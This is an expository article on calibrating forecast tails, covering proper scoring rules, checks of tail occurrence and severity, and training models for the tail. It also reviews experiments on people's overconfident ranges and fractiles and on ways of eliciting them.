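The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can barely change when a forecast gets the tail badly wrong. Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10,000. A forecast gives 99% weight to that distribution and 1% to a power law in which the chance of exceeding x dollars is (1 + x/10,000)^(−1.5). Its expected CRPS is about 3 cents worse than the $5,000 that the true distribution would score. Yet it puts the probability of a claim above $200,000 at about 1 in 10,000, when the true probability is 1 in 485 million.

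The result is about the limit of the tail, so it does not make scores useless for a 95th or 99th percentile. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need a high quantile instead of the index. In their work on tail calibration, Allen and colleagues proved that using several proper scores at once does not get around the result.

### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately from the overall score. They test both the chance that an outcome exceeds a threshold t and the chance that, if it does, it exceeds t by more than some distance. Multiplying the two gives the chance that an outcome exceeds t by more than that distance.

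For the first factor, the occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above the threshold t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. If the probabilities add up to 20 but 30 outcomes exceed t, the ratio is 1.5, so the forecasts understated the risk.

The severity check uses only the outcomes y that exceeded t. For each one, the evaluator calculates

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

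the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the outcome. Suppose an insurer gave a claim a 10% chance of exceeding $50,000 and a 2% chance of exceeding $80,000, and the claim came to $80,000. Then z is (0.98 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.8. If the forecasts describe severity correctly, the values of z spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tails are too light. A perfect forecaster passes this check even though it looks only at extreme outcomes, because it also conditions the forecast on exceeding the threshold.

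Testing severity alone would not reveal that a forecaster had made every tail probability ten times too high, because the shape of the tail would be unchanged and the values of z would still spread evenly. The occurrence ratio would reveal this error.

The occurrence ratio alone can also miss a serious error. Suppose an insurer knows that 10% of its policies are risky but chooses at random which 10% to label as risky. Its average forecast probability is right at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But most extreme claims come from risky policies, and the insurer has labelled 90% of those as safe. When a claim on one of these policies exceeds the threshold, it tends to do so by much more than the forecast implied, so the values of z cluster near 1. This cannot happen if a forecaster states the same distribution every time, and in that case a ratio that approaches 1 as the threshold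 rises is sufficient.

The threshold must be high enough to isolate extremes and low enough to leave enough data. Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model. They were too narrow overall, and their tail errors grew with the threshold.

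Two statistical corrections made the forecasts much better calibrated overall. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other assumed a generalized extreme value distribution. The logistic version had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) about 1% better, so someone choosing by that score would have picked it. But its tail was far too light, and the extreme-value version was much better calibrated there.

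Even the extreme-value version failed the severity test at 5 and 10 mm (p-values of 0.00 and 0.01) and the occurrence test at 15 mm (0.04). But the tests assumed independent forecasts, and one weather front can bring heavy rain to many stations. If exceedances at different stations on the same day had a correlation of 0.1, and days were independent, the 81,548 forecasts would estimate an exceedance rate only about as precisely as 6,700 independent ones, and the weaker rejections could be due to chance.

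### Training models for the tail

If developers can measure tail calibration, they can also train for it. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this on three-day-ahead wind forecasts for 124 UK weather stations. They counted wind speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile, as extreme. They compared a simple statistical model, a neural network that outputs a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that produces 250 possible wind speeds.

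After ordinary CRPS training, all three models were reasonably well calibrated overall, but their tail forecasts were not reliable. Wessel and colleagues then added either a direct penalty for tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training objective. The table shows the changes on later data, relative to ordinary training. Positive numbers are improvements, and the network results are averages over 100 training runs.

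| Model | Added term | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | Tail penalty | −4.77% | −187% | +65% |
| Simple statistical model | Weighted CRPS | −0.09% | −14% | +45% |
| Bell-curve network | Tail penalty | −0.12% | −16% | +2% |
| Bell-curve network | Weighted CRPS | −0.11% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −0.98% | −42% | +57% |
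| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | −0.15% | +1% | +49% |

The simple model's overall calibration error was small before the 187% loss, and in absolute terms its tail improved by more than its overall calibration worsened. Still, the weighted CRPS seems the better choice, because it improved the tails of all three models by 45% to 49% and barely worsened their CRPS. The direct penalty barely helped the bell-curve network on average. It improved the runs with poor tails but slightly worsened some that were already well calibrated.

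The repeated runs also show that ordinary scores are a poor guide to calibration in the tail. The 100 bell-curve networks differed only in the randomness of their training and had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their calibration above the threshold ranged from reasonably good to very poor. Both added terms reduced this variation.

A penalty on severity alone made the values of z more even but made the forecasts much worse on every other measure, because it did not account for how often extremes occur. Wessel and colleagues also wanted to study higher thresholds but did not have enough data.

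## Experiments on the fractiles people state

It takes hundreds of cases to detect that outcomes exceed a forecaster's 99th percentiles 2% of the time instead of 1%. Most people's extreme estimates have much larger errors, which a classroom exercise can reveal. Alpert and Raiffa (1969) described the best-known such exercise in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. They ran it with students in Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis. The students stated a median, the two quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) and two extreme values for each unknown quantity, such as the share of their fellow students who preferred bourbon to Scotch.

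In these experiments, the interquartile hit rate is the share of true values that fall between the stated quartiles, which should be 50%. The surprise rate is the share that fall outside the two stated extremes, which should be 2% if these are the 1st and 99th percentiles. In the first experiment, Alpert and Raiffa described the extremes differently to four subgroups of students. Asking for values ten times as rare made little difference. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the surprise rate was 46% for students who gave the 1st and 99th percentiles, and 40% for those who gave the 0.1st and 99.9th, where it should have been 0.2%. It was 47% for "minimum" and "maximum" possible values and 38% for "astonishingly" low and high ones.

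Three more groups answered ten questions, received a detailed report on their results with a plea to spread their extreme fractiles, and then answered ten more. In two of these groups combined, the interquartile hit rate rose from 33% to 44%, and the surprise rate fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, which included students from other departments, the hit rate rose from 36% to 43%, and the surprise rate fell from 21% to 9%.

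### Quartiles and outer fractiles compared

Other researchers soon repeated the exercise. Hession and McCarthy asked 37 graduate students 55 questions. Selvidge asked students to estimate how their classmates had answered a questionnaire; one group stated five fractiles and another stated seven. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked about 20 quantities. Schaefer and Borcherding gave 22 students four sessions with feedback, and Pickhardt and Wallace gave two groups five and six sessions. The table shows how often the true value fell outside the stated range, calculated from figures collected by Lichtenstein and colleagues. For calibrated people, this would be 50% in the quartile columns and 2% in the outer ones.

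| Study | Outside the quartiles, at first | Outside the 1st–99th percentiles, at first | Outside the quartiles, after feedback | Outside the 1st–99th percentiles, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups | 67% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, third group | 64% | 21% | 57% | 9% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding | 77% | 39% | 62% | 12% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, group 1 | 61% | 32% | 51% | 20% |
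| Pickhardt and Wallace, group 2 | 70% | 46% | 55% | 24% |
| Hession and McCarthy | 75% | 47% | – | – |
| Seaver and colleagues | 58% | 34% | – | – |
| Selvidge, five fractiles | 44% | 10% | – | – |
| Selvidge, seven fractiles | 50% | 7% | – | – |

Before feedback, the outer fractiles were further off than the quartiles in every row, both in percentage points and as a ratio. In Alpert and Raiffa's two combined groups, true values fell outside the quartiles 1.3 times as often as they should have, and outside the outer fractiles about 20 times as often. But the two ratios are similar if one counts the values that fell inside each range instead. The quartile ranges contained 33% of true values instead of 50%, and the outer ranges contained 61% instead of 98%, so each contained roughly a third fewer than it should have.

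The surprises are harder to explain away in the rows where the quartiles were about right. Good calibration near the centre evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration further out. In Selvidge's seven-fractile group, exactly half the true values fell between the quartiles, but 7% were still surprises. After five sessions, Pickhardt and Wallace's first group was nearly perfect at the quartiles, but true values fell outside its outer fractiles ten times as often as stated.

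Widening people's quartiles and outer fractiles by the same factor would not correct both, at least if errors are normally distributed. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) suggests stating a natural range and then widening it by a factor of about 1.5, which would raise coverage from 33% to 50% under a normal distribution. Extending this calculation to the tails implies that about 14% of true values would be surprises if people's outer fractiles were too narrow by the same factor as their quartiles. That is far fewer than the 39% in Alpert and Raiffa's two groups.

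A commenter on that post suggested that people think in terms of a normal distribution while their actual errors have much heavier tails, like those of a Cauchy distribution. With Cauchy errors, quartiles that contain 33% of true values would go with about 30% surprises, which is much closer to the observed rate. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) provides some independent support for heavy-tailed errors. In a large set of experts' point forecasts with known outcomes, the errors looked "very fat tailed". Pooling answers across questions and people may also contribute. Alpert and Raiffa saw large differences between questions and between people, and mixing small and large errors produces a heavy tail even if each person's errors on each question follow a bell curve.

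For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa also ignored the stated extremes and instead estimated them from a smooth curve fitted to each student's median and quartiles. This did not reduce the surprises, so the students' trouble was not confined to imagining extreme values.

### The missing median

None of these figures shows how often true values exceeded the stated medians, which would be the most direct comparison with the tail. Researchers rarely reported this rate because they were looking for ranges that were too narrow, and a range can be too narrow without shifting the median. If someone's guesses are too high as often as they are too low, true values will exceed their medians 50% of the time, no matter how inaccurate their 99th percentiles are.

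The experiments also asked too few questions to test medians well. Alpert and Raiffa's two combined groups supplied 1,670 distributions before feedback, but these came from about 167 people answering ten questions each. If everyone underestimates a quantity, everyone's median falls below it, so their errors are not independent. Suppose that everyone answered the same ten questions and that misses on the same question had a correlation of 0.2. The 1,670 answers would then be worth about 49 independent ones, and the standard error of the median's exceedance rate would be 7 percentage points. The same uncertainty could not explain a 39% surprise rate if the true rate were 2%.

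One study does separate high from low misses. Staël von Holstein asked 28 people to forecast temperature and rainfall in fixed categories, then estimated a continuous distribution from their answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 25% of outcomes fell below the 7th percentile and 25% above the 79th. The upper figure is only slightly more than the expected 21%, but the lower one is over three times the expected 7%. The forecasts were probably too high as well as too narrow. The usual surprise rate, which combines both tails, would have made the upper-tail estimates look worse than they were.

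### Weather forecasters and other experts

Professional weather forecasters were the first clear exception. Murphy and Winkler asked them for the median, the quartiles, and the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles of the next day's high temperature. If the forecasts were well calibrated, 50% of temperatures should fall between the quartiles and 25% outside the outer pair. In the first experiment, with 132 forecasts, the figures were 45% and 27%. In the second, with 432, they were 54% and 21%. These deviations are close to what chance would produce. In another study, by Peterson, Snapper and Murphy, 51% of 55 temperatures fell between the forecasters' quartiles, and another 16% fell exactly on a boundary.

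Lichtenstein and colleagues were unsure whether to credit the forecasters' good calibration to training, experience, the instructions or the quantity itself. Tomorrow's temperature is fairly easy to forecast, and forecasters learn the answer within a day. Murphy and Winkler also asked for nothing more extreme than the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles. Their result shows that people can state well-calibrated quartiles and moderately extreme fractiles, but not whether they can do the same for the 99th percentile, where Alpert and Raiffa's students did worst.

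People are not always well calibrated when they forecast temperatures. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked members of the public for 90% ranges for the high temperature a month ahead. The ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time in Pittsburgh and 29% in Washington, DC. But everyone in each experiment was forecasting much the same weather, so the gap between the cities may be due more to the weather in those weeks than to differences between the people.

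Other kinds of expertise have helped less. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews studies in which managers in fields such as petroleum and advertising gave 90% and 95% ranges that typically contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. Currency experts predicted exchange rates better than informed novices did, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the true rate between 40% and 56% of the time. Auditors did much better, with 93% of account balances inside their 98% ranges, though only after detailed training and chances to revise their answers. They were still too confident in the tails, but nearer the centre their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide.

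McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The experts' 90% ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowers it. These effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices. In a second experiment, both groups wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident.

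Expertise thus improved the central estimate but not the calibration of the bounds. Experts' ranges are still more useful, because they are narrower with the same hit rate. But taking an expert's upper bound literally can be risky. McKenzie and colleagues mention a leading US manufacturer that sized a new factory using its marketing staff's range of projected sales. Demand exceeded the range, and the factory could not meet it.

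Such errors can also accumulate. The US government's 1974 study of nuclear reactor safety used 5th and 95th percentiles to describe failure rates at each level of its analysis. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that if people had set those limits by judgement and made every range too narrow, the errors would compound instead of cancelling.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

People may ignore the requested confidence level. In a series of experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) found in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* that the width of people's ranges barely changed over a wide span of requested levels, whether the levels were expressed in numbers or words. People's stated confidence in their own 90% ranges could be 50% or less, and their hit rates were lower still. Researchers have since seen a similar insensitivity to the requested level in language models.

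People can look more overconfident in the tails without judging extremes any worse. Suppose someone always states a range that contains the truth half the time, whatever level an experimenter asks for. They will look perfectly calibrated at 50%, 40 points overconfident at 90% and 48 points overconfident at 98%. This can't fully explain the results for fractiles, because Alpert and Raiffa's students, who stated quartiles and extremes together, did place the extremes further out, though not nearly far enough.

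People may lack a good intuition for how far out the outer fractiles should be. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, told students that a town's annual rainfall had, for instance, a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of its average, and asked for the chance of its being within 3, 6 or 9 inches. Students' answers more often implied a distribution that was too spread out or nearly flat when the given range had a 95% chance than when it had a 75% chance. In a normal distribution, narrowing that 12-inch margin to 10 inches lowers the probability only from 95% to 90%, because so little probability lies in the tails. Anyone who expects probability to shrink in proportion to width will make a 95% range 1.9 times as wide as a 50% range, when a normal distribution calls for 2.9 times. The study tested how people interpret ranges, not how they produce them,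 but the same intuition would lead people to state outer fractiles too close to the centre.

Another possibility is that people would rather be informative than right. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an earlier experiment in which they offered people two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". They told people the true number was 159, but 90% still preferred the narrow estimate, which excluded it. If listeners judge estimates this way, speakers have good reason to give narrow ones, especially because listeners notice vagueness immediately and errors only later.

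Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. The first group answered as if to a friend, choosing between scales of different coarseness. The second gave 95% ranges, and the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus figure. The groups' ranges had similar widths and contained the correct answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively. Without the coarsest scale, which covered every possible answer, the first group's rate was 46%. People asked for 95% ranges therefore gave roughly the same ranges as people answering as if to a friend.

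Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors. In the 95% group, the average correlation between a range's width and the distance from its midpoint to the truth was 0.76, with both on a logarithmic scale. People gave wider ranges when they knew less, so Yaniv and Foster suggest reading a stated range as a forecast of the likely size of the error rather than as a bound.

The median person in that group would have had to widen every range 17-fold for the ranges to contain 95% of the answers, and the best-calibrated person 5-fold. A 17-fold widening turns an estimate of 200–260 million for the US population into a range from below zero to 740 million. With normally distributed errors and a 43% hit rate, widening the ranges about 3.5-fold would have been enough. The difference is another sign of heavy-tailed errors, although each person's factor depends mostly on their two or three worst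 answers.

### Are people really overconfident?

The preference for informative answers can also be used to defend the people who fail these tests. A narrower range rules out more possibilities, so people asked for a range have a reason to give a narrow one. They have no such reason when asked what value a population is 95% likely to exceed, because "at least 50 million" and "at least 60 million" are equally complete answers. On this argument, someone with perfectly calibrated beliefs could give 90% ranges that miss half the time, because they are offering a helpful guess rather than reporting a probability. That would explain why people give ranges of nearly the same width whatever confidence level is requested, and why they have so little confidence in their own ranges when asked about them separately.

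The argument is a good reason not to take interval experiments at face value, but it does not easily explain the fractile experiments. Alpert and Raiffa asked for separate fractiles, which should have removed most of the reward for narrowness, and still found surprise rates around 40%. In the Pittsburgh experiment, Haran and colleagues asked the same people for a 90% range and for 5th and 95th percentiles, and each of the two resulting intervals contained the temperature 74% of the time. Other experiments have found that asking for separate bounds helps modestly.

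Pitz had six people divide their distributions into three equally likely parts and, a few days later, choose between bets on those parts. They strongly preferred to bet on the middle part, although in his other experiments it had usually contained the truth less than a third of the time. They therefore seem to have been truly confident in the centre rather than trying to be helpful, but six people is a very small sample.

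In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore studied overconfidence without asking for ranges or percentiles. They varied the penalties for guessing too high and too low, and measured how far people moved their single best estimates in response. When the penalty for underestimates is larger, the best answer is an upper quantile, as with the pinball loss. People moved their estimates less than their knowledge warranted, so their implied upper quantiles were too close to the centre.

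In *Wide of the mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance events with known probabilities, such as where a ball would land after bouncing down through rows of pegs. If overprecision came from imagining too little variation, people's distributions should have been narrower than the true ones, but they were wider.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, explain how a forecaster's distribution can be wider than the true one but still too narrow for the forecaster's errors. A forecast must allow for both variation in the world and the forecaster's ignorance of that variation. Suppose commuting times in a city have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and a forecaster's guesses about the average are typically off by another 10. If both are normally distributed, a calibrated forecast needs a standard deviation of about 14 minutes.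 A forecaster who states 12 has a wider distribution than the true one, but their 90% range will contain only 84% of commutes. Moore and colleagues' participants likewise stated distributions that were wider than the true one, with ranges too narrow for the errors they made.

Soll and colleagues tested the explanation with 594 people, who assigned probabilities to ranges of commuting times, education levels, house prices, incomes and temperatures in randomly chosen US cities. Random selection guarded against trick questions, and bonuses rewarded honest probabilities. People's confidence was still about 10 percentage points too high on average. This result is the best reply to the informativeness defence, because people can't make their answers more informative by narrowing the ranges when the ranges are fixed. But the gap is far smaller than the 40 or 50 points common in interval experiments,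 so informativeness may well explain much of the remaining overconfidence in those experiments.

The participants knew fairly well how much the quantities varied, and their distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, but they had barely widened them to allow for their own ignorance. The half who learned the true median for each city before answering gave distributions just as wide as everyone else's but centred them better, and their average overconfidence fell from about 11 points to 8. A better central estimate improved calibration without changing how people thought about the tails.

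### From general knowledge to forecasts

Most of these experiments used questions with fixed answers, such as the population of a country. Such questions let researchers easily collect many answers and score them immediately. People are uncertain about these answers only because they don't know them, whereas next year's losses also depend on chance. Forecasters also often have past losses to consult. If people are overconfident because they don't allow for their own ignorance, they should be most overconfident on trivia questions.

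The results also depend on the choice of questions. In Pitz's experiments, the middle third of people's distributions contained the truth 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people. People therefore looked overconfident on the first two subjects and underconfident on the third. Lichtenstein and colleagues add that a few deceptive questions can make good calibration impossible for a whole group.

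Early researchers also ran some experiments on future quantities. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students manage a simulated factory and predict events one, two or three days ahead. The surprise rate was 7% at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three, and the students did not improve over 17 days of play. In another study, an expert predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year, and only 37% of the outcomes fell between his quartiles. He improved during the first few days and then stopped improving, although he learned every result.

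Brown's experiment comes closest to ordinary forecasting. He asked 31 people for fractiles of 14 quantities, including the US consumer price index for December 1970, and gave them extensive historical data for each. The surprise rate was 42%, no better than for trivia questions. On 11 of the 14 questions, people could have avoided every surprise by copying the lowest and highest values from the historical data.

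## Experiments on the way of asking

Brown's forecasters could see the historical highs and lows but still set their extremes too close to the centre. They might have used those numbers if the question had been asked differently. Researchers have tried asking for each bound separately, for bounds before a best guess, and for probabilities instead of values.

### Asking for each bound separately

Soll and Klayman (2004) compared three ways of asking for an 80% range. In the simplest, people gave both ends in answer to one question. In the second, they answered two questions, one for a value they were 90% sure the truth would exceed and one for a value they were 90% sure it would stay below. The third also asked for a median. The quantities in one experiment included car prices and basketball teams' winning percentages, and the students saw relevant facts, such as the size of the car, before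 they answered.

Asking for the two bounds in separate questions reduced overconfidence, but Haran and colleagues describe the gain as modest. The version that also asked for a median improved calibration too, and placing the median before, between or after the bounds made no difference to the hit rate.

Soll and Klayman argue that someone who considers each bound separately searches their memory twice and finds more varied evidence. But the second search raises the hit rate only if it moves the bounds outwards, for example because a question about high values brings high cases to mind. The hit rate is 100% minus the shares of true values below the lower bound and above the upper bound, and neither share would change if each bound came from its own random sample of memories but was otherwise set as before.

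Teigen and Jørgensen came closest to asking for an upper bound alone. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes how they asked one group for only lower bounds, another for only upper bounds, and a third for both. The bounds from the two separate groups were further apart than those from people who gave both. Thinking about one end at a time seems to push bounds outwards, but the distance between them does not show how much the upper bound moved. A wider range is also not evidence of a better central estimate.

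Splitting a forecast by date can also widen ranges. Jain and colleagues (2013) asked MBA students for 90% ranges for three financial indicators three months ahead. Students who forecast one, two and then three months ahead gave wider ranges than those who went straight to the third month.

### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues tried a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), which asks people for probabilities instead of bounds. They see all possible values divided into bins and state the probability that the answer lies in each. The probabilities must add up to 100%. To obtain a 90% range, the researchers start with the most likely bin and add its neighbours until the total reaches 90%, using part of the last bin if necessary.

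The table shows how often each kind of range contained the truth. In the third experiment, 334 people were asked when twentieth-century US presidents were first elected.

| Quantity | Direct 90% range | 5th and 95th percentiles | 90% range from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 29% | – | 74% |
| Presidents' election years | 54% | – | 77% |

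The midpoints of the bin ranges were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments, so the improvement came from the ranges' width. For the election years, the bin ranges averaged 36 years wide, compared with 18 for direct ranges. In Pittsburgh, though, the ranges between people's 5th and 95th percentiles were on average about as wide as the bin ranges (about 33°F and 32°F, respectively), yet contained the temperature less often. A few people had given percentiles that were extremely far apart, which raised the average width without making many more of the ranges contain the temperature.

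The bins may also have hinted at the answers in the temperature experiments. Apart from an open-ended bin at each end, the Pittsburgh bins ran from 40°F to 109°F, with a centre near 75, and the actual temperatures were between 67 and 73. In Washington, every version of the scale had its centre near 35°F, and the temperatures were between 31 and 40. Anyone who guessed near the middle of the scale would have done well. Haran acknowledges in his doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, that bins could act as cues. The election experiment reduced this problem, because everyone knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999 and the true years were spread across the century. The bins still raised the hit rate by 23 points, to 77%. This is better evidence for the method, although the hit rate was still well short of 90%.

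A range built this way does not necessarily end at the 95th percentile. Suppose someone gives probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to insurance claims of $0 to $10,000, $10,000 to $20,000, $20,000 to $30,000 and $30,000 to $40,000. The 90% range runs from $0 to $30,000, and the remaining 10% all lies above it. The researcher must calculate the 95th percentile separately, and it is about $35,000.

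Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, questioned whether the wider ranges reflect lower confidence. People who see a row of bins may feel they should put some probability in each, even those they consider impossible. Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence the same way for everyone. In one study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in bins, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. All of them rated their confidence that their prediction was within 5 points of the actual score, estimated the probability of this, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet that could pay 40 cents.

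Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments. Their 2021 poster, *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, lists 11,157 participants. Assigning probabilities to the bins sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident in their guesses. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suggest that assigning probabilities reinforces what people already believe.

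These results are consistent with the higher hit rates, because the confidence questions were about the middle of the distribution. Someone can become surer that a guess is within 5 points and still put more probability on extreme scores than a direct range would imply. The evidence is also mixed on whether people put some probability in every bin they are shown. Hu and Simmons found signs of this in two of their studies. But in the Washington experiment, two groups used 10°F bins, one on a scale covering 100 degrees and the other on a scale covering 200. If people put some probability in every bin, the longer scale should have produced wider ranges, yet the average width was about 33°F for both.

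Finer bins led to narrower ranges. People with twenty bins put probability in about six of them on average, while people with ten used about four. An upper quantile calculated from bins therefore depends partly on how the bins were designed.

It is also unclear whether using bins teaches people to give better ranges later. In the election experiment, people who had already used bins gave direct ranges averaging 21 years, compared with 16 for those who had not. In later experiments, Haran found that this carry-over depended on conditions such as the variety of examples people had seen. Hu and Simmons could not replicate the carry-over.

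### Letting people rate their own ranges

People tend to ignore the confidence level an experimenter requests, and the four-step method doesn't request one. Experts give a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then rate their confidence that the range contains the true value. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues tested the method in two studies of disease rates, with 21 and 24 health experts, and in a third study of marine invertebrate populations, with 34 ecologists and biologists.

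On average, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. This was much better than in earlier studies, but those studies used other people and other questions. Two of the studies also provided evidence against a three-step version with a preset confidence level. The four-step ranges were less overconfident than the three-step ranges by 0.61 standard deviations, but the size of this advantage is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18).

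Experts choose their own confidence levels, so researchers have to convert the ranges to a common level. Mandel and colleagues use a formula that stretches each side of the range in proportion to the confidence level. If someone's best guess is 100 and they are 60% confident in a range of 80 to 140, the formula multiplies both sides by 80/60 and gives an 80% range of 73 to 153. With normal tails, the correct factor would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range would be 70 to 161. The gap is larger for a 90% range, whose upper end would be 160 by the formula and 178 with normal tails. The formula is therefore a poor way to get a 95th percentile from someone who was only 60% confident.

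### Bounds before the best guess

People who recommend asking about extremes often expect it to improve the best guess too, because it makes forecasters consider unusual cases before settling on a typical one. Mandel and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this idea. In three experiments, 550 people estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones located in the head. Some gave a best guess and then lower and upper bounds. Others gave the bounds, rated their confidence and then made a best guess. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

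| Experiment | Average error, guess first | Average error, bounds first | Coverage of 80% ranges, guess first | Coverage of 80% ranges, bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 22.1 | 20.5 | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 21.6 | 19.7 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

Mandel and colleagues tested whether giving the bounds first improves the best guess, using three types of question in each experiment. The improvement was significant in only one of the nine tests, and they recommend scepticism about the method. However, all nine differences favoured giving the bounds first, and the pooled effect was 0.285 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). A small benefit, about 7% to 9% of the average error, seems more likely than none.

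Some of that benefit could come from excluding participants. The researchers excluded more than a third of the otherwise eligible people for incomplete or incoherent answers, which left 259 in the bounds-first groups and 291 in the others. If starting with the bounds led the researchers to exclude more of the careless people, the remaining guesses would look better even if the order didn't change anyone's thinking. The difference in group size is small enough to be due to chance.

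Mandel and colleagues found that the order of the best guess and the range had no reliable effect on the range's width or calibration. If people start from their best guess and adjust too little, ranges should be narrower when the guess comes first. Block and Harper (1991) had found the opposite, with better-calibrated ranges when people stated a best guess first.

Such a small improvement hardly justifies three additional questions if people need only a best guess, but if they need the bounds anyway, asking for them first adds no work.

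### Fixing the probability or fixing the value

An insurer can ask an expert for the cost that a claim has only a 5% chance of exceeding, or for the chance that a claim exceeds $50,000. The first question fixes the probability and the second fixes the value. Answers to questions with fixed values can still yield a quantile if the values lie on both sides of it. If an expert gives a 12% chance of exceeding $50,000 and a 4% chance of exceeding $100,000, the 95th percentile lies between those values, probably around $90,000. If the insurer had asked about no value above $50,000, it could only guess how far above $50,000 the percentile lies.

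Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, had people compare an uncertain quantity either with a probability shown on a wheel or with fixed values. Fixed values worked slightly but consistently better. They produced more accurate and precise quantiles, and people were less likely to contradict themselves. They were also a little faster to use, and most participants preferred them.

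*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) recommends fixing the probabilities and asking for values, but for a different purpose, identifying people who forecast well consistently. In the study, 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and in the other they divided 100% between ranges of values. People's accuracy in the first forecasting survey correlated more strongly with their accuracy in the last when they gave percentiles (0.58) than when they used ranges (0.26).

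Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the two formats used different scores. In the researchers' simulations, the bin scores differed little between forecasters when the outcome was unsurprising. A forecaster can also be consistent without being calibrated, for example by always setting the 95th percentile too low. Some participants misunderstood the percentile format and gave lower values for higher percentiles. The evidence slightly favours asking about fixed values to get calibrated upper quantiles.

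Other methods don't require people to name extreme values. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) showed people a range, asked for the probability that it contained the truth, and widened or narrowed it until that probability matched the target. This reduced overconfidence, but the improvement disappeared when people went back to producing their own ranges. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool in which people make a series of comparisons, and the tool builds a range from the values their choices have not ruled out. In four experiments comparing it with eight direct methods, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence and produced more accurate best guesses.

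### Combining several people's ranges

Even with better questions, most people's ranges are too narrow. Combining several people's ranges can help, but the result depends heavily on the rule used to combine them. Suppose four people give 90% ranges for an insurer's total claims next year: $10–30 million, $20–45 million, $30–50 million and $40–95 million. The claims come to $60 million, which only the last range contains.

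| Rule | Combined range | Width | Contains 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each bound | 25–47.5 | 22.5 | No |
| Average of each bound | 25–55 | 30 | No |
| Lower quartile of the lower bounds, upper quartile of the upper bounds | 15–72.5 | 57.5 | Yes |
| Average of the four probability distributions, assuming each is normal | 15–82 | 67 | Yes |
| Envelope: lowest lower bound to highest upper bound | 10–95 | 85 | Yes |

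Averaging the bounds gives a range as wide as the average individual range. People's errors partly cancel, which can improve the midpoint and raise the hit rate, but the range does not widen to reflect the uncertainty that their disagreement suggests. Averaging the probability distributions does widen it, because the combined distribution covers all four centres. The envelope can only get wider as more people join, so with a large enough group it contains almost everything and provides little information. In this example, someone who needs only an upper bound would get one as low as 47.5 or as high as 95, depending on the rule.

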